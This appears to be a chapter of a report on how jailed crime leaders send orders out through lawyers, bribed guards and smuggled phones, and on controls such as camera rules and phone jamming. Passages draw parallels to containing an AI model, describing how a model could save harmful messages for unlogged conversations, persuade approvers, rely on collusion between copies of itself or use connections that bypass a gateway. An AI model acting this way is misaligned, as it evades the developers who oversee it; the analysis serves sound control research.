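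Taghi has been in the Extra Beveiligde Inrichting (EBI), a small high-security unit at the prison in Vught, since December 2019. In February 2024 a court sentenced him to life for his part in six murders and four attempted murders, and he has appealed. The prison kept him in solitary confinement and could read his ordinary mail. NL Times (2024) reported that the state had paid him €2,420 for wrongful restrictions. The European Court of Human Rights has since put 21 of his complaints to the Dutch government, according to Serdouni in *Europees Hof stelt Nederland 21 vragen over Ridouan Taghi*. The complaints are mainly about whether his long isolation amounts to inhuman or degrading treatment.

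Lawyers were the main people the crime leader could talk to without the state listening. The justice ministry described their position when it drafted new prison rules (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Advies Raad van State inzake het ontwerp van een algemene maatregel*, 2025). Staff open a lawyer's letter only in front of the prisoner, and only to look for contraband. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a defendant must also be able to speak to his lawyer without anyone else hearing. A few others, such as the national ombudsman, have similar protection for their letters. But a prisoner chooses his own lawyer, whereas the doctors and chaplains who see him work for the prison. A lawyer in a long trial also has good reason to visit often.

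### Youssef T.

Youssef T. was Taghi's cousin and a member of his defence team. Police arrested him at the EBI in October 2021. NL Times' *Taghi worked on three scenarios to escape high security prison* summarises the case file, which the newspaper NRC had seen. Taghi wrote notes by hand, which T. photographed and sent on. Investigators found 69 of these photographs on T.'s tablet.

The notes described three plans to free Taghi. Two relied on trained professionals, who police suspected would strike at the prison or the Amsterdam courtroom. The third was to take prison staff hostage, and Taghi wanted T. to pass on orders to look up four of them at the tax authority. Four employees went into hiding. T. told investigators that nobody had passed on the employees' names and that he had not endangered them.

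A court sentenced T. to five and a half years for passing on Taghi's orders. The sentence, which DutchNews' *No Dutch lawyer will defend Taghi, appeal at standstill* (2026) dates to 2022, is now final. A disciplinary council later struck him off the register of lawyers, although he had already removed himself from it in February 2022. Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site, reported T.'s argument that the complaints against him were supposed to lapse if he left voluntarily. He also objected that the regional head of the bar had waited more than a year to file them. The council thought she had been right to wait until the criminal judgment was final. It found that his abuse of a lawyer's privileges had led to stricter rules at the EBI that affected other prisoners and their lawyers.

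### Inez Weski

Inez Weski was one of the best-known defence lawyers in the Netherlands, with a 45-year career. While working on Youssef T.'s case, investigators found messages between members of Taghi's family that pointed to a second line of communication. Prosecutors traced it to Weski, and police arrested her in April 2023.

On 21 May 2026 the district court in Rotterdam convicted Weski of taking part in Taghi's criminal organisation. DutchNews' *Court convicts Taghi lawyer but does not send her back to jail* (2026) reports that the judges found she had played an essential role in carrying messages in and out of Vught. The messages included a ledger of drug shipments, payments and debts. She used encrypted telephones at first, then USB sticks after police got into the telephone network. The evidence included 8,000 encrypted messages between Weski and Taghi's son Faissal, according to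 NL Times' *Lawyer Weski convicted of joining Taghi's criminal organization; No further jail time* (2026). Faissal had received a six-year sentence in January for crimes including international drug trafficking, according to University of Groningen's *6 jaar cel voor zoon Taghi* (2026).

The Brotherhood's "baby boy" message could convey one decision that its leaders had prepared in advance. Taghi could send accounts and get answers, which let him keep running a business.

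Weski denied the charges and refused to give a full account of her actions, citing her duty of confidentiality to her client. An innocent lawyer would be bound by the same duty, so her silence is little evidence either way. Her lawyers also argued that the state had violated her human rights by holding her at a secret location for nine days after her arrest. DutchNews, in its report of the verdict, said the judges rejected this argument and found that she had received appropriate medical care. But NL Times listed the nine days among the procedural errors that the court took into account, and added that the justice inspectorate had found the detention unlawful. Both reports may be partly right, since a detention can break national rules without violating human rights.

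Prosecutors had asked for four and a half years. The court sentenced Weski to 42 days, the time she had already spent in custody in 2023, so she did not return to prison. One reason for the short sentence was a mistake by the prosecution, which had shared confidential client information from her files with investigators. The judges considered this breach irreparable, and although they still admitted the evidence, they reduced the sentence. They also took into account that Weski, who was 71, was in poor health and had lost her career.

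Hart van Nederland's *OM niet in hoger beroep in strafzaak oud-advocaat Inez Weski* (2026) reported in June that neither side had appealed. Prosecutors thought a 42-day sentence did not do justice to what the court had found proven. But they were pleased that the court had accepted almost all their evidence and strongly condemned Weski's conduct, and they valued having a final judgment. The sentence therefore doesn't suggest that the judges thought carrying messages was a minor offence. It may still deter other lawyers less than the five and a half years that Youssef T. received.

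### Vito Shukrula

The investigation of the lawyer Vito Shukrula began in December 2024, when the AIVD, the Dutch security service, reported that he was passing messages from Ridouan Taghi to Taghi's network. DutchNews' *Third lawyer linked to gang chief Ridouan Taghi is arrested* (2025) says that investigators then received permission to monitor his telephone calls and other confidential communications. Police arrested him in April 2025 after he visited Taghi at Vught. Shukrula denies the accusation, and no criminal court has ruled on it.

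Fifteen months later the investigation was still unfinished and the case had no trial date. Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *OM* (2026) reported that prosecutors still suspected Vito Shukrula and intended to take the case to court. Drimble's *Justitie gaat oud-advocaat Shukrula van Taghi vervolgen* (2026) attributes the delay to legal procedures over confidential communications. That July a disciplinary council allowed him to visit prisons again as a defence lawyer, according to Drimble's *Vito Shukrula, opgepakte advocaat van Taghi, mag weer in gevangenis komen* (2026).

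Investigators found Weski through messages that people outside the prison had sent one another, and they began watching Shukrula because of a tip from the security service. Neither investigation started with prison staff noticing something during a visit. The Dutch state could monitor a particular lawyer's confidential communications once it had grounds for suspicion, but it needed another source to identify which lawyer to suspect.

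### Lynne Stewart

In an earlier American case, the government did listen. Lynne Stewart, a New York lawyer, represented Omar Abdel-Rahman, an Egyptian cleric serving a life sentence for a conspiracy that included plans to bomb New York landmarks. He was under Special Administrative Measures, which Stewart had promised in writing to obey. In May 2000 she visited him in prison in Minnesota with an interpreter. The next month she told a Reuters journalist that Abdel-Rahman no longer supported a ceasefire his followers in Egypt had been observing.

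The government had secretly recorded the visit under a warrant. Prosecutors used the recordings to argue that Stewart had helped hide from the guards what the interpreter and her client were discussing in Arabic. Stewart said that she was trying to keep her client in the public eye and had thought the rules gave lawyers room to do that. A jury convicted her in 2005 of supporting a terrorist conspiracy and making false statements. The judge sentenced her to 28 months in prison. An appeal court upheld the convictions but ordered him to reconsider the sentence, and in 2010 he raised it to ten years. She left prison at the end of 2013 because she was dying of cancer.

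Stewart publicly announced one political message, and prosecutors did not show that anyone died because of it. Weski secretly passed messages for a drug business but received a far shorter sentence. The difference in their sentences reflects American terrorism law and the Dutch prosecutors' mistakes as much as the harm either lawyer did.

The recordings gave prosecutors strong evidence but did not stop the message. Stewart released it a few weeks after the visit, and the government charged her nearly two years later.

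### The Dutch law of November 2025

A law in force since 1 November 2025 restricts contact for prisoners in the EBI and in slightly less strict units for intensive supervision. The justice ministry described the law to parliament in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026). The table gives the rules for the EBI.

| Contact | Rule |
|---|---|
| Telephone calls | Ten minutes a week, to people whom the prison has screened and who identify themselves at a set location before each call |
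| Visits | One hour a week |
| Lawyers | Confidential contact with two, with some exceptions |
| Meetings with lawyers | Staff watch by camera but may not listen |
| Doctors and chaplains | They see the prisoner in pairs |
| Temporary orders | The minister can cut off all contact except with lawyers |

Ten minutes of calls a week is about 43 minutes a month, which is within the range of 30 to 60 minutes a month that terrorists under Special Administrative Measures at ADX Florence got. Prisoners in the intensive supervision units may make three ten-minute calls a week.

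A prisoner can ask for an extra lawyer for a case in an area of law that his two lawyers do not know. A colleague can stand in for a lawyer who is ill or on leave. The prison returns letters from any other lawyer unopened. Staff who see something worrying on camera can interrupt a meeting, and the prison's director can then end it and must inform the head of the bar in the lawyer's district. Otherwise the prison deletes the images as soon as the meeting is over.

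In March 2024 Parliament voted for amendments that went further and would have let staff listen to lawyers' conversations in some form. After taking advice from the Council of State, which reviews Dutch legislation, the government concluded that routine preventive listening was incompatible with higher law, and a second bill removed it. The government also considered making lawyers visit in pairs, as doctors and chaplains must, but decided this would interfere too much with a defendant's right to choose his lawyer.

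Cameras might have caught Youssef T. if he photographed Taghi's notes during visits. They might also show a prisoner threatening a lawyer, and the ministry presents them mainly as a way to protect lawyers from pressure. But they can't pick up a spoken order, and they are not supposed to show the lawyer's papers, so a lawyer could write down a list of debts and appear to be taking ordinary notes. The limit of two lawyers would not have excluded Shukrula, because when police arrested Shukrula, he was one of only two lawyers representing Taghi.

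### The lawyers' strike

The Dutch bar had been discussing the cameras with the prison service since August 2025. The prison service could not show the bar real images from the meeting rooms until late October, days before the law took effect, partly because the wrong equipment had been delivered. On 18 November a group of criminal lawyers complained that it was still unclear how the supervision would work. Lawyers for prisoners in the EBI and the intensive supervision units went on strike, and courts postponed several cases.

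The lawyers feared that staff could follow what they said. Arno Rutte, the state secretary for justice, replied in Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025) that lip-reading was impossible because the cameras did not show the whole face. The prison service then had this tested by professional lip-readers, who could zoom in and replay the images. The lip-readers thought there was very little risk of staff reading lips, since staff have no training and see only live images from the side. They still recommended changing the camera angle, and the prison service agreed. Rutte seems to have been nearly right, but "impossible" was too strong.

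He also promised an independent audit and invited the bar and judges to inspect the rooms. These steps may not be enough for a lawyer whose client still suspects that somebody is following the conversation. A client who won't speak freely is harder to defend, even if nobody is listening.

The dispute continued in November 2026, when Taghi's new lawyer, Ronald van der Horst, asked the appeal court to visit the meeting rooms at Vught. He said that confidential conversation there was impossible and that staff next door could hear through a thin wall (Nieuws.nl, *Advocaten Taghi willen dat hof spreekkamers EBI bekijkt*, 2026). Prosecutors accepted that the arrangement was awkward but maintained that conversations were confidential. The court will decide on the visit at a hearing on 18 January 2027.

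No one has yet evaluated whether the law reduces crime directed from prison. The Council of State noted that the prison service, already short of capacity, had not formally tested whether it could carry out the rules. The ministry says it has been monitoring the effects since the law began, and plans a review within two years. It has also asked its research centre to work out what to measure, with results due at the end of 2026. The review will be difficult because lawyers who carry messages may become more careful.

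### An appeal with nobody to argue it

After Shukrula's arrest, Taghi had no lawyer for more than a year, and his appeal stopped. The bar drew up special arrangements for such cases and approached every criminal defence lawyer in the country. In May 2026 it announced that all of them had declined because of the impact of the case and the conditions they would have to work under. It published the statement through a communications agency and took no questions from journalists. Sven Brinkhoff, a professor of criminal law in Amsterdam, saw this as a sign of how threatened everyone involved still felt. He suggested that the judges could take on part of the defence's role by reviewing the points that earlier lawyers had raised.

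It did not come to that. The appeal court confirmed in June that Van der Horst and Anique Slijters would represent him, according to Nieuws.nl's *Taghi krijgt nieuwe advocaten in Marengo-proces* (2026). They wanted a year and a half to prepare, starting in September, and said they would otherwise withdraw. The court largely agreed, according to Nieuws.nl's *Hof honoreert eisen nieuwe advocaten Ridouan Taghi* (2026). The court will hear the substance of his appeal in March 2028 at the earliest. His 13 co-defendants expect their judgments in early 2027, according to Badel's *Ridouan Taghi moet wachten tot 2028*.

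It is hard to say how much the camera rules contributed. Taghi lost his last lawyer more than six months before they took effect, and the lawyers who declined also had reason to fear him or worry about becoming suspects. In a 2024 survey for the bar, 55% of participating lawyers reported facing aggression, threats or intimidation at work, up from 50% in 2022. Those figures cover lawyers in general, and representing Taghi was presumably riskier.

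### Closing the other channels

Rutte acknowledged in his letter on the strike that prisoners whose personal contacts are cut may misuse their lawyers instead. The ministry made a similar point in its notes on the new rules, about pressure on the two lawyers a prisoner has named. American wardens had feared a similar shift if the Bureau of Prisons capped calls.

Suppose sending a message is worth €100,000 to a crime leader, and he can get a smuggled phone for €5,000. He has little reason to offer a lawyer much more than €5,000, and most lawyers would refuse that. If the prison finds every phone, he can offer a lawyer €90,000 and still gain €10,000. He also has more reason to threaten a lawyer who refuses. Tightening every other channel therefore makes the protected channel through his lawyer more valuable to him.

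Limiting the number of lawyers can therefore fail if the pressure on those who remain rises enough. In an invented example, a prisoner has five lawyers, and each independently has a 20% chance of carrying messages. The chance that at least one does so is 67%, by the same formula as for catching at least one of several calls. Cutting the number to two lowers it to 36%. But if the prisoner's isolation leads him to put more pressure on those two, and the chance for each rises to 43%, the chance that at least one carries messages returns to about 67%.

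The Dutch cases are consistent with this argument but don't test it, because Taghi was already isolated when the first two lawyers carried his messages, and nobody has compared him with similar leaders who had easier ways to communicate. The other controls can still be useful even if they cause some displacement. A prisoner who has lost his phone may fail to find a willing lawyer, and investigators have fewer people to watch. But a prison that closes one channel should expect more attempts through those that remain and plan for them at the same time.

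### Unlogged conversations with an AI system

For a confined AI system, the closest equivalent to a lawyer is someone who can exchange text with the model without the developer reading or keeping it. Some customers have agreements under which the developer does not store their conversations. An outside evaluator might insist on similar privacy to work independently, and an employee might be able to run the model outside the logging system. They may all have good reasons. A hospital or law firm, for instance, may be unable to use a model if the developer keeps confidential information about its patients or clients.

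Taghi knew that his meetings with lawyers were confidential, and he had to know this for them to be of much use to his defence. A model does not have to know which of its conversations the developer keeps. If it can't tell, it can't save a harmful message for a conversation that nobody will check. This advantage is easily lost, because a customer may mention that the developer doesn't keep their conversations, or the model may infer it from the kind of work it receives.

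A prisoner also has a right to confidentiality with a lawyer, whereas an AI developer promises confidentiality to its customers and can choose the terms. It could, for example, have software check each message as the model produces it and then delete the text, so that no employee reads the customer's secrets. The Dutch cameras are similar, but they can't examine what anyone says. If the software missed a harmful message, though, investigators would have no text to examine. In Youssef T.'s case, they could still find 69 photographs on his tablet.

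A model could send unlogged messages to many more people than a prisoner could. If 10,000 customers have unlogged access, and each has one chance in 10,000 of acting on a harmful message, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. That calculation assumes that the model sends such a message to all of them. Most customers would also have much less reason to help than a cousin, or a lawyer who is afraid of a gang. Still, a developer that adds more monitoring to ordinary conversations should check who is exempt from it. If the developer doesn't trust a model, it could copy the two-lawyer rule and allow only a few vetted customers unlogged access to that model, though it would lose customers who can't accept logging.

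## Bribed guards and smuggled phones

A prison can limit a crime leader to two lawyers, but it needs guards, and hundreds of them may come near his cell in a year. A bribed guard can carry a message out or bring in a phone, which the prisoner can use to call anyone without the prison recording it. In 2013, federal prosecutors charged 27 officers at one American jail with helping the gang that dominated it.

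### The Baltimore City Detention Center

The Baltimore City Detention Center was a state-run jail that mostly held people awaiting trial. According to the Justice Department, the Black Guerilla Family was the dominant gang there and in several connected buildings. Tavon White, the gang's commander in the jail, was held on a charge of attempted murder and later pleaded guilty to it.

According to Correctional News' *Thirteen Corrections Officers Indicted for Racketeering with Gang* (2013), the first indictment named 13 officers, seven inmates and five other people, with allegations going back to 2009. A later indictment raised the total to 44 defendants. Thirty-five of them pleaded guilty and eight went to trial, according to KSL's *Inmate at center of Baltimore jail scandal gets 12 years*. CBS News reported that the jury convicted two officers, two inmates and a kitchen worker, and acquitted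 three other officers. That makes 40 convictions, the same total as in a law firm's article, *Forty Defendants, Including 24 Guards, Convicted in Widespread Corruption Scandal*. The article's count of 24 guards is also consistent with 27 officers charged and three acquitted.

The officers brought in phones, tobacco and drugs in return for payments, gifts or a share of the profits. According to the Justice Department, one smuggled Percocet (a prescription painkiller), marijuana and tobacco for White from 2011 to 2013, and two others who pleaded guilty admitted bringing in phones, pills and marijuana. Sexual relationships were another inducement. An officer who had worked at the jail since 2006 began sexual relationships with two gang members and smuggled goods for them to sell, the department said. Four officers became pregnant by White.

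In an intercepted phone call, White said he had made about $16,000 from the business in a month, several times what an officer earned. An officer with a share of such profits has a reason to bring in more and to keep honest colleagues from interfering. She also can't easily stop, because the gang could report her. An officer who would refuse to carry an order to kill may still agree to bring in tobacco because it seems harmless. The gang can then press her to bring in a phone and use it to give the order itself.

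In an affidavit in the case, an FBI agent blamed weak searches at the staff entrances and a disciplinary system that did little to deter officers. The agent also described how the gang taught new members to approach officers who seemed to have low self-esteem. Better searches would probably have helped a great deal, because officers smuggled repeatedly. If a search finds a hidden phone only 20% of the time, an officer who brings in one a week still has an 89% chance of being caught within ten weeks.

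The state prison department helped expose the corruption. According to the Justice Department, it joined police and prosecutors in 2011 in a task force that developed the case and recommended changes to prison procedures. That compares well with the federal Bureau of Prisons, which took no action on Rayful Edmond's calls for almost four years. But the smuggling had allegedly gone on for two years before the task force began and for four before prosecutors brought charges. In 2015 Maryland's governor closed the men's jail.

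White had also made himself useful to the people in charge. At his sentencing, prosecutors told the judge that he had reduced violence by forbidding gang members to stab anyone, and that he had taken a substantial risk by testifying against others. He received 12 years on the federal charge, which carried a maximum of 20. The Justice Department's *BGF Leader Tavon White Sentenced To 12 Years In Prison* notes that he had already received 20 years for the attempted murder. Officials at a short-staffed jail may find it convenient to have a gang leader who keeps order, and an officer who takes his money can tell herself that the arrangement makes everyone safer.

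### How many staff are corrupt

Surveys can't reliably show how many guards would take a bribe, so most figures cover only people investigators caught. The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* found that more than 425 Georgia prison employees were arrested for crimes on the job between 2018 and 2023, at least 360 of them over contraband. That is about 75 arrests a year in a workforce of several thousand, or very roughly 1% a year.

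In England and Wales, investigators recommended dismissing about 165 prison staff for misconduct in the year to June 2024, a third more than the year before. That is well under 1% of the workforce, and misconduct covers more than corruption. The rise may reflect more investigation, because the prison service set up a counter-corruption unit in 2019. In 2006, a leaked report by the police and the prison service estimated that at least 1,000 staff were corrupt, about 2% of the workforce.

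We can't tell from these figures whether Georgia's staff are more corrupt than England's, because an arrest and a recommendation of dismissal require different evidence. The figures also leave out people who would take a bribe but have never been offered one. As a working assumption, 1% is a reasonable guess for the share of staff a prisoner could corrupt, though it may be low for a prison with a powerful gang.

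### The chance that somebody will help

Suppose a prison has 500 staff, each with a 1% chance of being corruptible. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them is corruptible is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%.

On average, the prison would employ five corruptible people. Better vetting reduces the danger slowly. If it cut each person's chance of being corruptible to 0.1%, the prison would still have a 39% chance of employing at least one.

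A two-person check works much better under the same assumption. Say the prison divides its staff into 250 fixed pairs, and a phone can get in only if both members of a pair are corruptible. The chance for any one pair is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The chance that there is at least one such pair is

1 − 0.9999^250 ≈ 2.5%.

This result depends on who chooses the pairs. There is a 96% chance that the 500 staff include at least two corruptible people. If two of them know this about each other and can swap shifts to work together, the check is almost useless. The prison could instead draw new pairs at random every day. With five corruptible officers, two of them would be paired on about 2% of days, and the chance of at least one such pairing in 100 days would be 87%. But neither would know that the other was corruptible, and they would have one shift to find out. Fixed pairs are less likely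 to put two such officers together by chance, but they give a corrupt officer months to try to corrupt an honest partner.

When a gang recruits staff, one officer's chance of being corrupted depends on whether others already have been. An officer who works for the gang can tell it which colleagues are in debt, introduce them and assure them that it pays. Colleagues who see her profit without being punished have less reason to refuse, and the gang can threaten those who refuse anyway. One Baltimore officer admitted acting with others.

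The table shows how quickly this weakens the check. Each officer still has a 1% chance of being corrupt, but a corrupt officer's partner is more likely to be corrupt.

| Chance that a corrupt officer's partner is also corrupt | Chance that at least one of 250 pairs is entirely corrupt |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 2.5% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 39% |
| 50% | 71% |

The Baltimore case is very different from the first row. If the jail had employed 500 officers, each with an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance of finding 27 or more corrupt officers would have been less than one in 100 billion. Part of the explanation may be that poor pay, searches and discipline made every officer there more likely to be corrupt. We can't tell from the number of charges how much of the corruption came from these conditions and how much from officers recruiting their colleagues, but either would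 undermine a two-person check.

The prisoner also has to find a corruptible officer before an honest one reports him. Let *s* be the chance that an officer he approaches accepts, and *t* the chance that one who refuses reports him. If he keeps approaching officers until one accepts or reports him, his chance of success is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*t*).

With *s* at 1% and *t* at 10%, he succeeds only 9% of the time. If he can pick out a group of officers in which 10% would accept, his chance rises to 53%, which is why the Baltimore gang's advice on whom to approach was valuable. The prison can lower that to 18% by getting half of the officers who turn him down to report him. Getting officers to report offers may be easier than making them incorruptible, but an officer is unlikely to report a gang leader to a supervisor who might be working for that leader.

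For an AI system, the corresponding rule would require two employees to approve any change that gives a model wider access. The developer, not the model or the first approver, should choose the second approver. The evidence on persuasion is more relevant than the evidence on bribery to whether a model could persuade these employees to approve a change. If the approvers are programs, two copies of one model are a poor choice, because whatever fools or tempts one will probably work on the other. In the table's terms, the chance that the partner also fails could be close to 100%. A person and a program, or two quite different models, would be more independent, though both might still rely on the same misleading log.

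### Murders ordered by phone from California prisons

Smuggled phones have made ordering crimes from prison far easier than it was for the Aryan Brotherhood's leaders in 1997. In February 2025, after a month-long trial in Fresno, a federal jury convicted three of the gang's members, Kenneth Johnson, Francis Clement and John Stinson, of racketeering. Evidence at the trial showed that prisoners had arranged five murders on the streets of Los Angeles County, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aryan Brotherhood members found guilty of ordering L.A. County murders from prison* (2025).

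The jury found Clement guilty of all five murders and Johnson of two, the Justice Department (2025) reported. In October 2020 the two men ordered the killing of Allan Roshanski, and Ruslan Magomedgadzhiev also died. Clement and Johnson received life sentences, and Stinson received 20 years. According to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Aryan Brotherhood leaders sentenced for ordering murders from California prisons*, the gang's crimes in the case ran from 2016 to 2023, and its leaders used smuggled phones to direct fraud, robbery and drug trafficking.

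In 1997 Tyler Bingham needed a go-between, invisible ink and 13 days to get a four-word message to Lewisburg. A prisoner with a phone can give an order and answer questions about it in one call. If the target is outside prison, such as on a street in Los Angeles, a lockdown like the one that prevented two killings at Florence can't protect him.

More punishment may not deter men like these, who were already serving life sentences. After the trial, the Los Angeles Times (2025) asked whether the convictions would make any difference. It noted that federal custody is stricter, and that high-risk prisoners in Colorado have "virtually no access to one another or the outside world". But it was unclear whether the three would leave California, and Stinson's lawyer did not expect him to go straight to a federal prison. Bingham and Mills ordered their war from the same Colorado prison, so the newspaper's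 description is too strong for at least part of the prison's history.

Smuggled phones can also give investigators a way to listen to the prisoners who use them. In a related case, prosecutors showed that Brotherhood members had run a large heroin and methamphetamine business from California cells, according to the Justice Department. In August 2015, Ronald Yandell had two inmates kill another at a prison near Sacramento in exchange for membership of the gang. About a year later, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) intercepted calls in which he boasted about the killing on a smuggled phone. The Justice Department reported that the DEA also heard another member, Troxell, order the murder of a prisoner at Calipatria, and that officers acted in time to protect the man. The DEA already knew which phones to monitor and was listening when Troxell gave the order, whereas no one was listening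 when Anthony Jones's order was recorded in 1997, so that recording saved nobody.

The gang kept plotting after the trial. In April 2024, one of the convicted men's associates, Pat Brady, was recorded on a call passing on a request for a killing to a man outside prison. The target was apparently a defence lawyer who had called one of the defendants a "rat" in court. Police arrested the man Brady had called that same month, but the lawyer learned of the plot only much later, according to Prison Legal News.

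### Detection, managed access and jamming

Searches alone have not kept phones out. The Georgia Attorney General's Office reports that the state's prisons seized more than 15,500 phones in 2024, nearly one for every three prisoners. An earlier survey by the Urban Institute, a research organisation, found that 20 state prison systems recovered 25,840 phones in one year, an average of about 1,290 each. Georgia may have far more phones than other states, or it may search more thoroughly.

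Prisons can also try to make a smuggled phone useless. The table compares the main ways of doing so.

| Method | How it works | Effect on approved phones | What staff can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and disabling | Sensors identify a phone, and an official asks the telephone company to cut it off | None, if the identification is right | Which phones are in the prison |
| Managed access | A local network captures every phone in the prison and connects only approved ones | They keep working | Which phones try to connect, and how often |
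| Jamming | A transmitter fills the phone's frequencies with noise | They stop working within the jammed area | Very little |

Managed access works because phones connect to the strongest suitable signal, which inside the prison comes from the prison's own antennas. This local network checks each phone against a list, passes calls from approved phones to the ordinary network and blocks the rest. It can let emergency calls through from any phone. The equipment is expensive, and the prison has to keep updating it as telephone companies change their networks.

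An AI developer can do something similar by routing a model's connections through a gateway that allows only approved destinations. This is easier than catching radio signals because the developer usually owns the cables. But the gateway only controls connections that go through it, so it would not stop an employee from giving the model a connection that bypasses it.

South Carolina was the first state to detect smuggled phones and have companies turn them off. Its $18.5 million system requires staff to identify each device and wait for the company to act, and officials have compared the work to "Whac-A-Mole", according to Route Fifty's *Feds vote to move forward with cellphone jamming* (2025). According to Broadband Breakfast (2025), the state disabled about 2,600 phones at six prisons in 2024, which is about 50 a week.

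The delay before a phone is disabled matters as much as the number of new phones. If 50 new phones come into use each week and each works for two weeks, about 100 are working at any time. Cutting the delay to two days would reduce that to about 14. This would badly hurt a drug business that needs hundreds of calls, because its managers would keep losing their phones and contact with their suppliers. It would do much less to prevent an order to kill, which takes only a minute on the phone.

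Jamming would remove that interval, which is why South Carolina's officials wanted it. They also hoped it would block the wireless signals people use to fly drones into prisons. But jamming would also leave the police with no calls to intercept. If California had jammed its prisons in 2016, Troxell might not have been able to order the murder at Calipatria by phone, but the DEA would also have lost the wiretaps that helped convict the gang's leaders. Jamming seems preferable when the authorities don't know which phones matter, which is usually the case, but when they do know, listening for a time may save more lives.

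### American rules on jamming in 2026

The Communications Act of 1934 forbids deliberately interfering with licensed or authorised radio signals. Federal prisons could already use jammers, but state prisons could not. In 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave states an alternative by requiring telephone companies to disable smuggled phones when prisons ask them to (FCC 2021). Few prisons used it. The United States has well over 1,000 state prisons, but according to Prison Phone Justice, by September 2025 the FCC had approved only 16 officials to make such requests and authorised the necessary systems at 34 facilities.

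That month the FCC proposed to allow jamming by changing what counts as an authorised signal. It reasoned in its announcement that a phone smuggled into a prison has no authorisation, so the law does not protect it from interference. The FCC said every state already treated such phones as contraband.

The commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, told the story of Captain Robert Johnson in support (*Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, 2025). Johnson was good at his job of finding phones at Lee Correctional Institution in South Carolina. In 2010 a gunman shot him six times at his home, and he survived. A prisoner had ordered the attack on a smuggled phone. An officer who knows what happened to Johnson has reason to ignore smuggled phones even without a bribe.

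The telephone industry feared that jammers would disrupt legitimate calls outside the prison walls. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued in its *Letter to FCC Regarding Combating Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities* (2026) that the FCC was replacing the plain words of the law with a weak reinterpretation to which courts would not defer. It added that the new definition would not solve the problem, because a jammer affects every device in the area and some devices in a prison are lawful. This second objection seems hard to answer with a definition, but a prison might address it in practice by jamming only cellblocks where nobody may carry a phone.

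On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted unanimously to allow state prisons to jam phones. According to Neenan's *FCC Unanimously Approves Prison Jamming Order* (2026), the order creates a category of unauthorised signals that includes those from contraband phones. Before it can start jamming, a state must apply separately for each prison, describe how the equipment will work and show through tests that it will not affect service outside the prison (Newsradio WFLA Orlando, *FCC Approves State Prison Cellphone Jamming To Curb Contraband*, 2026). South Carolina expects to begin with Broad River Correctional Institution.

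Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, had asked in 2025 for a smaller pilot programme. She voted for the order but still worried about emergency calls and home security systems. Authorities describe smuggled phones as the leading security threat in American prisons, according to the Associated Press's *FCC gives state prisons the go-ahead to jam signals from contraband cellphones* (2026). Their assessment helps explain why the vote was unanimous, but it does not show how much jamming will reduce crime.

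### What trials of phone controls have counted

Officials have tried these controls in several countries. They have mostly counted phones and blocked connections, which are easy to record.

| Place | What officials tried | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2011 | Managed access for 11 days | Phones and attempted connections | Nearly 2,600 phones and more than 25,000 blocked attempts |
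| Federal prison at Cumberland, Maryland, 2018 | A short-range jammer in one cell | Signals | Phones in the cell lost service, while phones 20 feet away kept it |
| South Carolina, 2024 | Detection and disabling at six prisons | Phones | About 2,600 disabled |
| Scotland, mid-2010s | Blocking equipment at two prisons | Signals and phones | Prisoners reportedly found ways round it |
| Rio Grande do Norte, Brazil, 2016 | Jammers at a prison near Natal | No systematic count | Gang attacks across the state |

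None of these tests had a comparison group. The Californian test showed that the state had a great many smuggled phones and that the equipment could block many calls. It couldn't show how many calls got past the equipment, or how many of the blocked ones concerned crime. There were fewer than ten attempts per phone over 11 days, so many of the owners may have been trying to reach their families. In 2012 the California Council on Science and Technology, which advises the state, concluded that managed access was not ready for wide use and urged better searches of people entering the prisons. The Cumberland test was an engineering test of interference, which is the issue the FCC's new rules address.

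The Brazilian case is the only one with an obvious effect on crime, which was an increase. When the state government began installing the jammers, a gang burned buses and attacked public buildings in dozens of towns, and the federal government sent troops. This reaction suggests that the gang valued its phones highly, which is some evidence that losing them would have hurt it. But a government may have to withstand widespread violence before it sees any benefit.

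The FCC requires states to apply for one prison at a time, which makes a better study possible. If a state starts jamming at some prisons a year before others, researchers can compare the crimes traced to prisoners in the two groups over the same period. They would need to track gang leaders who move between prisons and watch for more bribes and more messages sent through visitors and lawyers. They would also have to allow for lost evidence, because investigators trace many crimes through the phones themselves. Jamming could therefore reduce the number of crimes traced even if prisoners ordered just as many.

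### Whether cheaper legal calls would help

Prisoners' advocates argue that the high price of legal calls drives people to buy smuggled phones to talk to their families. The best-known evidence comes from New York, whose prison department told the FCC that it had confiscated fewer than 100 phones in 2012, while comparable systems seized more than 10,000 a year. The department thought its low call prices were part of the reason, but this was its own opinion rather than the result of a study. Price is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because prisons also differ in how they search, how staff behave and whether a gang organises the trade.

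The FCC reversed direction in October 2025 and raised its limits on call prices. The new limits are up to 83% higher than those it adopted in 2024, according to *Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps* (Bertram, 2025). An hour of calls a day from a state prison could now cost $198 a month, compared with $108 under the earlier limit. The FCC (2025) said that its earlier rules had created "unacceptable risks to safety and security" and made calls less available. Lower prices might reduce the number of smuggled phones, but they might also reduce the screening of legal calls, which callers help to pay for.

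Besides cheap calls, a smuggled phone gives a prisoner internet access and calls with no time limit, no list of approved numbers and no recording by the prison. Free official calls would therefore appeal most to prisoners who want to talk to their families and least to someone who wants to order a murder. Suppose a prison system has 1,000 smuggled phones, and prisoners use 50 of them for serious crime. If cheaper official calls persuaded half of the other 950 owners to give up their phones, 525 would remain, including all 50 used for serious crime.

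That could still help. Investigators would have about half as many phones to sort through, and a corrupt guard would lose many of his customers, which might make the trade less worth the risk. He might also charge more, which a gang leader could pay. California made prison calls free in January 2023, and Connecticut, Minnesota and Massachusetts have also done so. A much better test than New York's experience would be to compare phone seizures in these states before and after the change, using similar states as a control and allowing for how hard staff searched.

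## Isolating crime leaders in Italy and Brazil

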